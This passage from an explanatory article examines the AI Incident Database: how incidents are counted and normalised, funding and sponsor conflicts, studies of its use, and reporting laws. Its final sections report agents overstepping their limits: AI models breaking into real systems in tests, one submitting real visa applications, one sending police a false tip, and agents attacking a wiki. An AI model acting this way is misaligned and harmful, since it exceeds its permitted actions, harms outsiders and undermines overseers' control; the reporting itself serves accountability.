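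The best-known annual figures count incidents by the date they happened. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gave 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% on the year before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave 362 for 2025 and still gave 233 for 2024, although the database's editors had since added more incidents from that year. Comparing each year's first count is reasonable if the delay is the same every time, because the counts are then about equally incomplete. But it doesn't correct for changes in how hard the editors searched. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the counts for past years keep changing and that the true numbers are probably higher.

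Every count also depends on press attention, which may fade once a kind of failure becomes routine. The OECD says on its monitor's website that AI incidents have been receiving more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure the rate of harm either, because more stories about AI investment would lower it without making any system safer.

### Dividing incidents by use

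Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming safer, because the amount people use AI also changes. If incidents doubled while use grew tenfold, there would be fewer incidents per use. Aviation safety figures divide deaths by flights or distance flown, but nobody has an equivalent measure for AI.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper on insuring AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to build one for generative AI. McGregor is among the paper's many listed authors, but the analysis came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI is insurable.

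The company combined four measures into an index of incidents: relevant AIID entries, lawsuits, and the moderation figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Its index of use combined the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models processed, and business spending on AI models, which it counted twice. The company divided each measure by its starting value, usually from 2023, and averaged the results.

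By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level, growing by roughly 100% a year. The index of use had reached 19.26 times its 2023 level, growing by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen by about 80%. When the company repeated the calculation leaving out one measure at a time, the ratio still fell by between 69% and 89%.

This useful first attempt makes a plausible case that AI use has grown faster than publicly recorded failures, but it is much weaker evidence that AI has become safer to use. Leaving out one measure at a time shows that no single source accounts for the result. That check can't detect an error that several sources share, and the most likely error is that the records have not kept up with use.

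The AIID's count of relevant incidents roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold. To keep the ratio of incidents to spending level, a handful of editors would have had to record 25 times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023, so the ratio would have fallen steeply even if the risk per use had stayed the same. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of greater public attention. They describe their conclusion as "directional but not definitive" and note that it depends on only three years of data.

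The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. This comparison is also flawed, because a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it, and many of its actions prevent harm. But both figures at least concern the same company's products.

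The ratio of incidents to use also gives every incident the same weight. Trout and colleagues argue that the worst cases are becoming more serious even as the ratio appears to fall. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. By 2025 and 2026, families were suing AI companies over deaths.

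## The Responsible AI Collaborative and the effort to prevent repeated failures

For its first 16 months, the database was a project of the Partnership on AI. In March 2022, after funding rose fivefold, McGregor and his collaborators formed the Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate non-profit, to run it. They advertised for staff in the AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022), and the team was complete by July. Schwartz (2022), in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*, listed eight people, including Neama Dadkhahnikoo, a volunteer who became executive director. Four of the eight were engineers, and only Khoa Lam worked solely as an editor. Their first projects included machine translation and software to detect new incidents. They also planned to show advice on prevention beside the incidents, which came closest to the paper's purpose.

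Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant to help maintain the database, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. In February 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-science organisation UL Research Institutes, took over development of the software. The Collaborative remained responsible for the data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024).

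### Who pays for the record

By early 2026 the database needed a steadier income. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reported that in November 2025 the site transferred as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole database. Traffic in December exceeded what its servers could handle for free, and hosting costs jumped. He counted more than 400,000 active users in 2025, though this count doesn't measure how many were designing a product, and he wondered whether AI agents accounted for some of the December surge.

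McGregor doubted that philanthropic grants were a good way to fund routine maintenance, so he turned to companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. He announced a one-year trial with a limited number of sponsors, led by Trustible, which sells software for managing a company's AI systems. Sponsors would get early and guaranteed access to incident data, chances to promote their brands, and "direct input into the development of the database".

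This creates a conflict of interest. A compliance firm sells more when customers worry about AI failures, and McGregor's pitch relied on that. He wrote that people need solutions once they have seen the problem in incidents. A sponsor might reasonably ask for better search tools, but it might also prefer broader definitions of harm or categories that suit its own product. The only safeguard McGregor and his colleagues have spelled out is that the database takes no paid blog articles, which doesn't cover what editors record or how they label it. The Partnership had a rule that its directors, some of them from funding companies, did not decide the substance of projects, but McGregor announced nothing similar for sponsors. Readers have some protection because they can check any entry against the reports behind it.

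### Matching old incidents to new products

An incident at one company can lead another to change its product only if somebody connects the incident to that product. McGregor's original scenarios relied on a product manager or engineer thinking to search the database. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes how Trustible tries to make the connection automatically. Kornilova is Trustible's director of machine learning, but the company did not pay for the article.

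The obvious method is to search for the name of the model or vendor, but it works badly. A popular model collects incidents from many unrelated uses, and the most relevant incident may involve a different model altogether. Trustible compares what the systems were for:

1. A generative model writes a short statement of the purpose behind each incident, worded as somebody might have written it before the system went into use.
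2. It also reduces a company's description of a planned system to its intended use, leaving out details such as data handling and review status.
3. The software converts both statements into numbers and measures how similar they are, much as Russo and colleagues' program did with reports and incidents.

The first two steps matter because press reports mostly describe what went wrong, while a company's paperwork describes what it wants to achieve, so comparing them directly would miss many matches. With the purposes written out, an incident in which a coding assistant produced unlicensed code can be matched to a company planning a different tool that suggests code as developers type. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy also recorded each system's goal, but experts had to assign the labels by hand.

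Kornilova and colleagues warn that an empty result doesn't mean a product is safe, because the database over-represents events that attracted media or academic attention. The generated summaries may also misstate a system's purpose. The software can only use what a company has chosen to write down, which may leave out confidential details. Kornilova and colleagues report no figures on how often the matches are relevant, and no case in which a client changed a product because of a match.

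Matching by purpose also has a drawback they don't discuss. In McGregor's best example, an engineer working on a self-driving car learned from the jaywalking cameras in Ningbo. Catching jaywalkers and driving a car are different purposes, so this method would probably rank that incident low. It should be better at finding familiar failures in similar products than at finding lessons that carry over between fields.

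### What studies have measured

Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) began *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* with failures that had recurred at different companies. Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. A Microsoft chatbot repeated hate speech in 2016, and a South Korean company's chatbot used offensive language about minorities in 2020. Feffer and colleagues attributed such repeats largely to practitioners not knowing about earlier cases, though they had no evidence of what the engineers at Meta or the South Korean company knew.

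Students tried out the database in the first lecture of an elective graduate course. Each student browsed ten incidents, and teams of four then looked for one missing from the database and submitted it. Of the 36 students who took part, 30 completed questionnaires before and after the exercise. Two-thirds said it had made them more motivated to take the course, and nobody reported being less motivated. After the exercise, more students named safety or accountability as the most urgent concern, and fewer named fairness, privacy or transparency.

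The study had no control group, two of the three researchers helped teach the course, and students answered the second questionnaire within three days. It is decent evidence that browsing incidents interests students who have already chosen a course on AI and society, but it provides no evidence about what they later built.

Practising developers may already know much of what the database could tell them. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on ready-made AI models and surveyed another 86. They then sorted 874 AIID incidents by the concerns raised in the interviews. Developers were generally aware of possible failures but often took inadequate precautions, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. Of those surveyed, 87% rated reliability as very or extremely important, yet reliability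 problems appeared in half of the incidents. The developers complained of unclear policies, poor documentation and a lack of time and staff.

The comparison revealed one possible blind spot. Developers gave irresponsible or unintended use by customers the lowest importance score of any concern, but it featured in 31% of the incidents. The score was still 4.21 out of 5, so developers weren't dismissing it. The incidents are also a biased sample, since journalists can see a customer misusing a chatbot far more easily than a fault in its training data. Gao and colleagues used the database only for comparison, so they can't show whether reading it would have improved anyone's precautions.

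Companies have contributed very little to the record. The database began tagging official responses in 2023, in the hope that developers would explain what had gone wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents with 4,743 reports and found 163 reports tagged as responses, across 48 incidents. Only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or deployer. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, parents or legislators, or comments obtained by journalists. Even the official statements, such as Microsoft's after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, promised to learn from the incident but did not say what the lessons were.

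Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original mission and argue that it is more useful for studying how institutions react to harm. In one of their cases, Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. McGregor wanted this kind of change, but the lawsuit helped bring it about, and the police were correcting their own failure instead of learning from somebody else's.

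The largest study, from November 2026, looks at what companies tell investors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the AIID with two other collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, to get 9,001 incidents. More than two-thirds came from the OECD. US-listed companies have to warn investors about risks that could matter financially, so the researchers checked whether each company's filings had mentioned the type of risk involved. They could do this before and after the event for 1,901 incidents:

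| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They reported the incident itself in 33 cases. Language models did most of the classifying, and their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. The matching was lenient, because a vague warning about inaccurate AI could count as disclosure. The comparison excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private companies.

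None of these four studies measures prevention. A company can warn investors about a risk without reducing it, or fix a fault without mentioning it in a filing. The most relevant evidence comes from older research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. US mines had fewer injuries once operators had to tell investors about their safety records, and AI companies reduced the differences in their systems' error rates after an outside audit publicized them. Publicity can therefore help, but in both cases the public got comparable figures on named companies, whereas the AIID offers separate stories.

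Allmendinger and colleagues also list some products that did change. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The researchers attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

### Why companies did not join

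McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections of incidents and share them, but in June 2026 he wrote that this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped". He does say that his project helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, which then prompted work at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. This is plausible, since he belongs to the OECD's expert network and has written for it on the subject, but it rests on his own account. The claimed influence also concerns how institutions describe incidents, which is easier to agree on than sharing the data.

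McGregor blames legal liability for the companies' absence. A person suing over a defective product has to show harm, and an incident record documents it. Courts can order companies to hand over these records, so the most honest and detailed account of a failure may also help the other side's lawyers most. He pointed to a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, when about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies do collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

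Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, takes nearly the opposite view. She argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that reporting lowers legal risk, because a company that studied incidents and made improvements can prove it acted responsibly. Her argument is persuasive for a company that fixes the problems it finds. But a company that records a danger without acting on it creates evidence against itself, and a lawyer advising a company beforehand can't be sure whether it will fix the problems it records.

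McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could well make each company's products safer, but it is a considerable retreat from the 2021 paper, in which he complained that teams had nowhere to learn about failures at other companies. If the lessons stay within each company's legal department, newcomers still have to rely on the press to learn about those failures.

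He suggests that governments start with security incidents and clearly label them as such. Governments have decades of experience sharing information about software flaws, and companies generally accept that this sharing helps everyone. A government record of harmful products meets more resistance because it may increase powerful companies' liabilities.

### The disclosures of 2026

A few months later, leading AI companies were publishing detailed accounts of their own failures. On 16 September OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour and a voluntary policy on what it would disclose, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which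 its Claude models had broken into real systems. The company called the behaviour misaligned and released a transcript for other researchers to study.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes more cases, which Anthropic disclosed in October. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

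These disclosures show that fear of lawsuits doesn't always keep companies quiet, so McGregor's explanation is incomplete, but they don't refute it. Many of the failures happened during testing and did limited damage, so few people had much to sue over. A company can publish a case like that much more easily than an internal account of its chatbot's part in a user's death.

Not all the disclosures were prompt or voluntary. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had attacked a wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that company lawyers had pressured them and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. The press made this incident public, as the AIID has always relied on it to do.

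The companies also published on their own websites, so somebody else has to collect the cases. For its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used an AI agent to search public documents. The search found 24 usable incidents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in a METR assessment anonymously shared only two more. METR noted that the public accounts often gave very little information.

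### What the law requires

The US government responded to Anthropic's October disclosures within days. Hoefer reports that a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, investigate root causes and share near misses. These practices would supply much of the information that press reports lack.

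But the agencies' guidance covers different events from most of those in the AIID. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit this definition, but a deepfake scam does not, even if the victim loses a lot of money, because the software did what the fraudster wanted.

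Mandatory reporting is narrower still. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also requires reports to the authorities. McGregor notes that both laws cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that nobody has yet built the means to collect, analyse and distribute such data on a large scale. A regulator may spot a pattern in confidential reports, but engineers at other companies will learn from it only if the regulator shares it.

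On 18 June 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that comes closer to McGregor's original idea. It would direct the standards agency NIST to set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. McGregor welcomed the voluntary start because the programme could begin with security and later expand to other harms. But a voluntary programme leaves companies with the same legal reasons to stay silent. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

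A rival proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, and the department to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS. Its listed incidents include models trying to evade human oversight, so it too starts with loss of control rather than the scams, wrongful arrests and faulty recommendations that make up much of the AIID.
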